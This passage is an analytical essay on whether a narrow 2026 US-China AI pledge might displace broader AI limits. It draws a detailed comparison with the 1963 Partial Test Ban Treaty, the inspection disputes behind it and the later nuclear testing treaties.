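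The department issued the restrictions three days before the leaders met, so the timing doesn't support the idea that the understanding caused them. They also had another obvious cause, a scandal at Nvidia and pressure from Congress for tougher controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to control remote access, and senators wanted tougher laws. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the scandal strengthened those in Congress who favour a harder line on China.

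Nor did the understanding push competition into chips. Washington had been restricting sales to China since 2022, two years before even the Lima statement.

The American side of the record fits better with agreement and competition running on separate tracks. AsiaOne reported that, in the same interview where he described the understanding, Bessent said Washington had curtailed remote access and would have the proper chip restrictions in place. He apparently saw no conflict between the understanding and these restrictions, and a government can want to win the AI race while still ruling out one dangerous use of the technology.

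But the tracks do affect each other. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions on chip sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If he was right, concern for good relations had held back export controls until the scandal made further delay too politically damaging at home.

Beijing doesn't accept that the tracks are separate, at least in public. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the new restrictions "run counter to the common understandings" between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions departed from the two leaders' consensus.

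Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport that week, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If Bessent's account of the meeting is right, Xi also agreed to the military rule while the chip dispute was unresolved. This suggests Beijing can keep a small agreement separate from the dispute when it wants to. It might not do so for a broad agreement, because a limit on training would directly involve the chips.

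The restrictions might even help a broader agreement. They target renting and smuggling, two of the routes that McGuire wanted Washington to close so that Beijing would fall far enough behind to want limits. The chip rule could do more for a future agreement than the Shenzhen understanding does if his theory is right, but if it's wrong, the rule has mainly added to Beijing's distrust.

In the carbon tax experiments, the retirement nudge didn't affect support for the tax because people saw retirement and climate as different problems. This suggests that a pledge about military operations would do little to reduce support for limits on training, unless people think of both as "keeping AI under human control". They might, since Xi has used that phrase for AI in general.

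### Was there a broader agreement to displace?

Defenders of small deals can answer that displacement, like the effort spent on negotiating, matters only if a broader agreement was possible. There is no sign that American and Chinese officials in Shenzhen were discussing broad limits on AI.

Trump ruled out such limits before he sat down with Xi. He told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report of the same speech, describes him as opposing "globalist" regulation. Bloomberg's wording rejects strong rules of any kind, while Anadolu's rejects international ones in particular. Either position would rule out a strict treaty with China, and neither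 can have resulted from any understanding the two leaders reached later that day.

Experts had expected little more. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said after the September summit that both countries valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, but that modest steps might lead to closer diplomatic ties.

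An easier agreement on another subject, such as farm trade, may take the place of a broad AI agreement. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy so that they could show results and build trust. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour, and Trump used part of his opening remarks to discuss Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farmers.

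This answer is convincing for November 2026 but less so for later years. Suppose a serious AI accident in 2028 made both governments willing to consider limits on training. Officials who opposed such limits could point to the pledge and the incident channel as proof that the two countries already had the problem under control. Kratsios has already warned against letting the dialogue move towards global governance, so at least one senior official wants it to stay narrow. He would presumably oppose a broad agreement anyway, but an existing narrow one would give him a more attractive alternative to offer.

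Governments could reduce this risk by stating which dangers a pledge doesn't address. The researchers restored support for the carbon tax in a similar way, by explaining how little the nudge would do. Presidents who want credit for a success have little reason to point out what it leaves out, so that job will probably fall to legislators, campaigners and journalists.

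## How the 1963 test ban came to leave out underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had spent almost five years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests when they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. It forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. In Shenzhen, by contrast, no one was discussing a broad agreement that a small one could displace.

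### Fallout and the first talks

In early 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what the testers had expected. Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the three nuclear powers held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. A study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

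Public alarm made nuclear testing politically damaging. President Eisenhower complained in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The pressure on Washington grew in March 1958, when Moscow announced that it was halting its tests. Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first asked scientists whether anyone could police a ban.

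### Explosions and earthquakes

The scientists who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 agreed that a test in the atmosphere is hard to hide. Its debris drifts across borders, where aircraft can collect it, and its pressure wave travels a long way through the air. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once.

Rock traps most of the evidence of an underground test, so distant stations have to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. Seismologists can compare the first movement at several stations to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but after a small explosion that movement may be too faint to read.

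The experts proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts, which they thought could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that the network could not identify. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection.

Their report encouraged Eisenhower to offer a one-year halt in testing if the other two powers did the same. Negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three countries stopped testing after a final rush of tests.

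The technical agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959 American negotiators presented new data from their last underground tests. As Jacobson and Stein (1966) recount in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, the Americans now believed that about twice as many earthquakes resembled an explosion of a given size as they had previously thought, and that the first movement of the ground was a less reliable way to tell the two apart. If so, the proposed network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, larger than the Hiroshima bomb, unless governments added posts and inspections. The Soviet delegate refused to reopen the experts' report and accused the Americans of looking for an excuse to send in more inspectors.

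He was partly right to object. US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that nobody established the error until 1962. The experts' original estimate was also weak because it relied on data from a single underground explosion.

Opponents of a ban also worried that a country could cheat by setting off a test in a huge underground cavity, which would muffle it. Eisenhower's science adviser told him in July 1959 that a 100-kiloton explosion might in theory look like a half-kiloton one. Such a cavity would have been very hard to dig. A 10-kiloton test needed one of about a million cubic metres, the volume of a sphere 124 metres across.

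### From twenty inspections to seven

At first the West wanted inspections to follow automatically whenever a tremor met agreed criteria, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each one. In May 1959 Khrushchev proposed a compromise in which the parties would agree on a fixed number of inspections a year, and the two sides then argued over the number.

The two sides came closest to a broad treaty in the spring of 1960. Washington had proposed to ban underground tests only if they registered above magnitude 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. Moscow accepted this on condition that everyone also suspended smaller tests while scientists worked on detecting them. The leaders planned to meet in Paris that May to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

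| Date | Yearly inspections in the Soviet Union that the West asked for | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May–June 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of tremors | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Left open | None |
| November–December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, then 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Left open | None |

The American figure of 20 inspections came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above the threshold, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose five of the 100 were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site when they reached one. Twenty inspections would then have a 68% chance of exposing at least one test, eight a 35% chance and three a 14% chance.

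But the result depends as much on the number of suspicious tremors as on the number of inspections. If better seismology cut the 100 tremors to 40, three inspections would have a 34% chance of exposing a test, almost as high as eight had before. American research published in 1962 found fewer earthquakes on Soviet territory that could be mistaken for tests than Washington had assumed. The United States lowered its demands partly for this reason. Moscow went further and concluded that inspections were unnecessary.

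Real inspectors could have used intelligence to choose sites better than at random, but they could also have searched the right valley and found nothing. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought in December 1959 that an inspection had a "very small" chance of success.

### Cuba and a misunderstanding

The halt in testing ended on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, when the Soviet Union exploded the first of a long series of bombs. One of them, at 50 megatons, was more than three times as powerful as the American bomb of 1954. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks and atmospheric ones the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

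The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more interested in a deal. Messages between them had also been slow during the crisis, so on 20 June 1963 their governments signed the Hotline Agreement, which set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Like the AI incident channel of September 2026, the hotline did not limit weapons or require inspections.

The test ban talks restarted with a misunderstanding. In late October 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told a Soviet scientist that if the Soviet Union accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably reduce the number it was asking for. At about the same time the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number with a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that Dean had said two to four inspections would be enough, and offered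 two or three. Dean insisted the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten.

Kennedy was nevertheless "exhilarated" by the letter, because Moscow had again accepted the principle of inspection. He postponed American underground tests while officials met in Washington and New York. The Americans first wanted to settle what an inspection would involve, including how large an area the team could search and who would choose the site. The Soviet delegation wanted agreement on the number of inspections before it would discuss those details. The talks failed, and the United States resumed testing in February.

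Khrushchev later told Norman Cousins, an American editor acting as a go-between, that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three inspections because he believed this would secure a treaty. He said he felt betrayed when Washington asked for more. This account suited him, but Wiesner's conversation makes it believable.

### Why neither side gave way

Khrushchev's stated reason for refusing more inspections was espionage. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer, and that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were helping to bring in spies. A few months earlier Soviet security had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed military secrets to Britain and the United States. Eisenhower had also given Khrushchev grounds for suspicion by saying in 1959 that he valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified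 observers" into the Soviet Union.

The Western plan for the control posts would also have been intrusive. Each post would have had a staff of 61, mostly foreigners, and the whole network would have employed about 10,000 people, more than twice as many as the United Nations Secretariat. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". He had the most to hide when he was weakest, as Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspection would predict.

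Fear of spies explains why Moscow resisted the control posts and 20 inspections better than it explains why it would accept three but not five. Khrushchev had asked for precautions against spying, such as Soviet aircraft with covered windows and a ban on cameras, and Kennedy had agreed to "reasonable" ones. By Khrushchev's account, politics also held him back. He had promised that three inspections would be enough, and he expected his opponents at home and in Beijing to say that any further concession would only invite new demands.

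Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five inspections, but he had less room to compromise than that suggests. A treaty had to pass the Senate, where conservatives in both parties already thought the American position too soft. Burr and Montford conclude that testimony against a treaty from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would have doomed it. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara was willing to accept some risk of undetected tests because he thought a world without a ban was more dangerous.

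The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing, so no number of inspections could meet their objection. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could stay ahead in nuclear weapons only through "an energetic test program in all environments". Edward Teller, the best-known scientist on their side, also wanted to continue tests and told officials that the Soviet Union could hide underground ones.

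Soviet generals had pressed Khrushchev to break the moratorium in 1961. A total ban would have preserved an American lead, since the United States had carried out nearly 200 tests by then and the Soviet Union, according to one of its diplomats, only 70. McNamara told Kennedy that a total ban would probably favour the United States for this reason. There is less evidence about what Soviet weapons designers wanted in 1963, but they had an obvious reason to want more tests.

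The military's wish to keep testing was probably the hardest of these obstacles to overcome, at least in Washington. Better instruments could reduce the number of inspections needed, and precautions could make spying harder, but a total ban would still have ended the test programmes, while a partial ban let them continue underground.

### Ten days in Moscow

Partial bans had been proposed several times before 1963. John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested one internally in January 1959, but Secretary of State Dulles thought that retreating from a full ban would let Moscow blame Washington for the failure of the talks. Eisenhower offered Moscow a ban on atmospheric tests three months later, and Kennedy and Macmillan offered another in 1961. In August 1962 the West put forward two draft treaties, one for a full ban and one that left out underground tests. Moscow rejected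 all these offers. It had proposed its own ban on tests above ground in November 1961, but only if everyone also stopped testing underground, with no inspections.

In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. He also announced new talks in Moscow, still aimed at a comprehensive treaty, according to an *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, a series from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. In East Berlin on 2 July, he said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors.

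The American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, still raised a full ban when they met Khrushchev on 15 July. Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. He compared the promise of safeguards against spying to a cat promising not to eat mice or the bacon lying in the room. From then on the talks covered only a partial ban, and the negotiators initialled the text on 25 July.

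Both governments were also thinking about China. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing, which was close to building a bomb, and told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev was not interested in joint action, but he was quarrelling bitterly with Beijing, and Harriman believed he wanted to show the world that China was refusing to cooperate.

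### What the treaty says and who refused it

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An underground explosion also breaks it if radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's borders. It is much easier to tell whether a test took place above or below ground than whether it exceeded seismic magnitude 4.75, the limit diplomats had discussed in 1960. The ban also matched what countries could detect at the time, so each could monitor the others with its own equipment, and the treaty created no control posts or inspectors.

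In the preamble, the parties say they seek to end "all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and are determined to keep negotiating. The treaty sets no date or procedure for doing so. An amendment needs a majority that includes all three original parties (Centre for International Law, *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1963), so any of the three can block one.

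The treaty has no end date, but a party can leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The White House needed this clause to win over the Senate. Harriman's draft of the clause mentioned nuclear explosions, which in practice meant Chinese ones. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the phrase, perhaps because it would look as if Washington were pressing Moscow to restrain China. The compromise text left out nuclear explosions, though they were almost certainly what "extraordinary events" meant.

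In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* on 26 July, Kennedy (1963) reminded Americans that both sides could already destroy the human race several times over. He argued that the treaty would reduce fallout and tension, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and make the country safer, according to the JFK Library's *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). The three powers signed the treaty on 5 August. The Senate approved it 80 to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October.

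More than 100 other states signed the treaty, but France, China, Albania and Cuba refused. Kennedy had hinted to President Charles de Gaulle that American help might make French tests in the atmosphere unnecessary. De Gaulle replied that France could not accept help that came with conditions on how it used its weapons. The Chinese government saw the treaty as hypocrisy by countries that had already finished their most important tests.

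### Was a full ban within reach?

Jacobson and Stein give the best evidence that the powers came close to agreement. By their account, after the exchange of letters in December 1962 the remaining differences at last seemed negotiable, and many people thought a treaty was in sight. Both governments accepted some inspections, and they soon agreed that each country could run its own seismic stations. Kennedy would have settled for five inspections a year, and Khrushchev had offered three. If Wiesner and Dean had been clearer, Khrushchev might have started with a lower offer and left room to compromise.

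Burr and Montford think other problems would have prevented a treaty even if the two sides had split the difference on the number of inspections. The US arms control agency reached a similar conclusion in a classified history, now in the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025). It judged a full ban "impossible to conclude" in 1963 because of the dispute over verification. The agency had taken part in that dispute and so had some reason to regard it as unavoidable, but the failed talks in New York support its view. The delegations had not agreed on how an inspection would work, and five inspections in the wrong places would have been of little use.

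The historian Vojtech Mastny (2008) asks in the title of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a general easing of the Cold War. Khrushchev had wanted to pair the ban with a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Harriman and Hailsham put him off because the idea alarmed West Germany and other allies. Moscow might have offered more on inspections in return for such a pact, but Khrushchev showed no sign of this in July.

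A full ban was therefore probably out of reach by the time Harriman arrived in Moscow. The two leaders had a better chance of signing one the previous winter, but Kennedy would then have had to get it through the Senate. To win the Joint Chiefs' support for the partial treaty, he promised them well-funded laboratories, better monitoring, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and an "aggressive" programme of underground testing. He could not have promised the underground tests under a full ban.

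## What the 1963 test ban led to

The United States and the Soviet Union tested more nuclear weapons after the Partial Test Ban Treaty than before it, but they moved the tests underground. They also negotiated further limits, and in 1996 the United States and Russia signed a ban on all nuclear tests. Some people cite these later agreements as evidence that the 1963 treaty was a stepping stone to a full ban, while others see it as a substitute for one because testing continued for three decades.

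### Testing before and after 1963

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 1,030 American tests and 715 Soviet ones. The first column for each country below covers every test that was not underground.

| Period | American, above ground | American, underground | Soviet, above ground | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 1963 | 215 | 132 | 219 | 2 |
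| 1964 to 1992 | 0 | 683 | 0 | 494 |

The treaty required more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. The Soviet Union had tested only two weapons underground, so it gave up the kind of testing it had almost always done.

The totals exaggerate the increase because the second period was longer. Yearly averages are a fairer comparison:

| Years | American tests a year | Soviet tests a year |
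|---|---|---|
| 1951–62 | 25 | 18 |
| 1964–70 | 45 | 16 |
| 1971–80 | 21 | 24 |
| 1981–92 | 14 | 12 |

American testing nearly doubled in the seven years after the treaty. Soviet testing fell slightly, then rose above the American rate in the 1970s. Neither country again tested as often as in 1962, when the United States held 96 tests and the Soviet Union 79. But both were catching up that year after a halt of almost three years.

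The treaty did far more to reduce fallout. A United Nations scientific committee estimates that the average person's yearly radiation dose from weapons tests peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and fell to about 0.005 by the end of the century. France and China refused to join and held around 70 more tests in the atmosphere, the last of them a Chinese test in 1980. Some underground explosions also leaked radioactive material. But the two superpowers, which had conducted 434 of the world's 528 atmospheric tests, held no more. Burr and Montford call this a significant success for public health. Both countries had already paused atmospheric testing by the end of 1962, and the treaty kept that pause in place.

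### Four promises to the Joint Chiefs

The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and make Americans less vigilant. They supported it in return for promises to meet four conditions, known as safeguards, which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reproduces. The first called for a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests. The others covered laboratories, readiness for atmospheric tests and monitoring.

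President Kennedy gave Senate leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on these points in a letter of 10 September 1963. The letter helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty with 14 votes more than it needed. Kennedy may have promised more than he had to, but nobody knows how many senators would have opposed the treaty if the Joint Chiefs had.

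Some senators saw the treaty and underground testing as a package. In the debate recorded in *NUCLEAR TEST BAN TREATY* (1963), a supporter reassured a colleague that the administration intended to keep America's nuclear superiority through intensive underground testing.

The safeguards gave the weapons laboratories a strong claim on the federal budget for decades. They probably did more to maintain a high rate of testing than to create it, since the United States had already conducted 47 tests in 1963, slightly more than in 1964.

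The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests gradually lapsed. In 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced it to keeping a "basic capability", because readiness was expensive, atmospheric tests would have been unpopular and underground tests had made them less important. In 1993 Congress banned all spending on that capability. By then the United States had given up the means of breaking the 1963 ban quickly, though nobody had required it to. The promise to keep testing underground lasted longer. When the Senate restated the safeguards in 1990, it dropped the words "comprehensive" and "aggressive" from that promise but kept "continuing".

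### Did weapons development slow down?

Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said in 1971 that without the underground tests conducted since 1963, the United States would not have had its new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. He said it might instead have had missiles "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Walske had an interest in defending the test programme, but both missiles existed, and each carried several warheads that could strike separate targets.

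The ban stopped tests of the largest bombs. The biggest underground test, an American one in Alaska in 1971, was just under five megatons, about a tenth of the largest Soviet explosion of 1961. The limit mattered little, because both countries' armed forces increasingly wanted warheads small enough to fit several on one missile, and they could test those underground. Salem Press judges that the treaty did not stop or even slow the arms race, which is about right for the United States. The Soviet Union may have lost some time while it learned to test underground, since it held only nine tests in 1964.

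### The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

The first major agreement on nuclear weapons after the test ban was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without such weapons promised not to acquire them. Its preamble refers to the promise in the 1963 treaty to seek an end to all tests. This shows that the drafters had the earlier treaty in mind, but not that the 1968 treaty depended on it.

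Fear that many more countries would soon build a bomb helped bring about both treaties. Kennedy said in March 1963 that there might be "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear powers in the 1970s. Ireland had proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, five years before the test ban, and the UN General Assembly had endorsed the idea in 1961. China's first test, in October 1964, made the danger more obvious and showed that the test ban could not stop a determined country from going nuclear.

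The main dispute delaying the Non-Proliferation Treaty was over an American proposal for a nuclear fleet that several European allies, including West Germany, would help to run. Moscow feared that this would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. The two governments could agree on a text only after Washington abandoned the fleet. The test ban may have helped them talk to each other, but the dispute had little to do with testing, and the change in American policy was probably more important.

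### A limit on the size of underground tests

In 1974 Washington and Moscow signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Two years later they agreed to the same limit for peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals, so that neither could disguise a weapons test as construction.

The 1963 treaty led directly to the threshold treaty, which limited the underground tests that the earlier one had allowed. In 1960 the two sides had nearly agreed on a threshold of about 20 kilotons, but in 1974 they settled for one more than seven times higher. In the meantime, the armies and laboratories had found uses for underground testing, and the new limit left most of those uses legal.

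The 150-kiloton limit also shows why a rule based on degree can cause disputes. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. Many seismologists thought American officials were overestimating the explosions, because the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a bomb of the same size looked bigger. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The two countries then negotiated stricter verification, and in 1990 the Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to none.

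### Two attempts at a full ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried again for a full ban in October 1977. The Soviet government made concessions it had refused in July 1963. It agreed to voluntary inspections and to foreign-designed seismic stations on its territory, and it offered to suspend peaceful nuclear explosions. But American weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States needed occasional tests to be sure its ageing weapons worked. The talks were already slowing when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. They ended in 1980 without a treaty, and President Reagan did not resume them.

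Inspections had been an obstacle in 1963, but when Moscow began to give way on them, people who relied on underground tests still opposed a full ban. This is some of the best evidence that the partial ban became a substitute for a full one. The laboratories would have wanted to keep testing anyway, but the safeguards had helped to preserve the testing programme they were defending.

The next attempt was to amend the 1963 treaty itself. The treaty lets a third of its members demand a conference on a proposed amendment, and a group of non-nuclear countries used this right to propose extending the ban to underground tests. The conference met in New York in January 1991. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and each could block it as an original party. The members agreed only that the conference's president should continue consultations, by a vote of 74 to 2 with 19 abstentions.

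The conference shows that a clause allowing a treaty to expand isn't enough if the states that must change their behaviour can veto the expansion. But the treaty did give non-nuclear countries a way to put the subject on the agenda that they would otherwise have lacked.

### The 1996 ban

By then the Cold War was ending. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990 and announced a moratorium a year later. In 1992 the US Congress included a nine-month halt to testing in a spending law, and the United States has not held a nuclear test explosion since September of that year. Negotiations on a worldwide ban began in 1994.

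The Non-Proliferation Treaty added pressure for a full test ban. It was due to expire in 1995 unless its members extended it, and the nuclear powers wanted it to last indefinitely. This gave the non-nuclear states something to trade, which they had lacked at the 1991 conference. They agreed to an indefinite extension, and the 1995 conference also adopted a goal of completing the test ban by 1996.

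The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. President Bill Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The 1996 treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, so it is a brighter line than the 1963 ban or the 1974 threshold.

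The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 listed countries with nuclear reactors, and nine of them have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, although President Clinton had offered six safeguards and the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty with those safeguards in place. Opponents doubted that the country could maintain its weapons without tests or catch others cheating. The 1963 treaty needed only three governments to ratify it, and it took effect two months after they signed.

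### The ban in 2026

As of 2026, the comprehensive treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and Russia joined them when it revoked its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Most countries have kept to the ban anyway. North Korea is the only one known to have exploded a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in September 2017.

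On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, quickly denied that the United States planned nuclear explosions, and it had not held any by late September 2026. A week after Trump's post, President Vladimir Putin said Russia would respond if the United States tested, the Russian state news site Vesti reported in September 2026. In August the UN's disarmament chief had warned that new tests could set off an arms race, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

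The current dispute is about very small tests. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a low-yield nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that China denies testing and that the seismic data are inconclusive. Short-notice inspections could help settle such questions, but international inspectors have no right to conduct them until the CTBT enters into force.

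Better instruments might narrow the gap. On 30 September the US government set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear ones, according to the NNSA (2026), which maintains American nuclear weapons. Diplomatic progress has been slower. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

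### Did clean air remove the pressure for a full ban?

Critics of the 1963 treaty argue that it removed the public's main reason to care about testing. Before the ban, parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk, and about 50,000 women marched against nuclear weapons in 60 American cities in 1961. Underground tests in Nevada rarely gave people elsewhere a similar reason to protest.

Opinion surveys fit this argument. The historian Paul Boyer noted that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. The treaty can't explain the whole drop, because the Cuban crisis had also passed, relations with Moscow had improved, and Americans had other worries, including civil rights.

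Events in Kazakhstan provide more direct evidence. Underground tests there leaked radioactive gas in February 1989, and people who could now see testing as a danger to their own health once again demanded an end to it. Within weeks of the leak, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov had started a mass movement to close the site. Soviet tests fell from 16 in 1988 to seven in 1989 and one in 1990. Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to limit testing, but the protests made it much harder for his generals to continue.

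The partial ban probably weakened the demand for a full one, but this matters only if that demand could have produced a full ban. Suppose that by rejecting a partial treaty in 1963, the three powers had kept a 10% chance of a full ban by the end of 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union held 1,123 tests from 1965 onwards, so holding out for a full ban would have prevented about 112 tests on average. It would also have left a 90% chance of no treaty, in which case either country could have resumed atmospheric tests. With a 50% chance of a full ban, holding out would have prevented about 560 tests on average, and the critics would have a much stronger case. But five years of intense public pressure had not settled the dispute over inspections or changed the Joint Chiefs' minds, so 10% seems more realistic than 50%.

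### What the partial ban made easier

Defenders of the treaty often point to the agreements that came after it. For example, Gerber (2023), in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, calls it precedent-setting and notes that others followed. The sequence alone is weak evidence, because fear of nuclear war could have produced all of these treaties. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* credits the Cuban Missile Crisis with helping to break the deadlock in 1963. The crisis may also have helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later, but it can hardly explain why governments agreed to a full ban in 1996.

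A better argument is that the partial treaty helped improve detection. The fourth safeguard, one of the promises Kennedy made to pass the treaty, committed the United States to improving its monitoring, and more than a thousand underground explosions gave seismologists practice at recognising them. By 2003, Burr and Montford wrote, monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton, a fifth of the size that experts had aimed for underground in 1958. This made a full ban easier to verify and removed much of the technical objection to it, although another of Kennedy's promises had kept the underground tests going.

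The treaty also gave later campaigners a promise they could quote and a legal right to call the 1991 conference, but a full ban still required a change in the great powers' interests. The treaty's strongest effect was on atmospheric testing. None of its three original parties has tested above ground since, and France and China eventually stopped too.

On balance, the 1963 treaty helped only a little towards a full ban on nuclear testing. It helped with verification and set a precedent, but the end of the Cold War and the bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty did more. It also partly substituted for a full ban, because it reduced public pressure and protected underground testing, though it probably did not prevent one that was about to happen.

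### The comparison with AI

McGuire bases his view that China lacks a sense of danger about AI partly on the history of the test ban. He writes that nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union had produced "zero substantive results" until the missile crisis. This is slightly too strong, because both countries had signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent. But he is right that they accepted limits on their main test programmes only after the crisis.

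Negotiators could choose a line for AI as their predecessors did in 1963, by banning only what outsiders can detect. An agreement would then ban very large training runs, as the treaty banned atmospheric tests, but allow small research projects, as it allowed underground tests. Armed forces and companies might also demand their own safeguards, such as more money for whatever AI work stayed legal.

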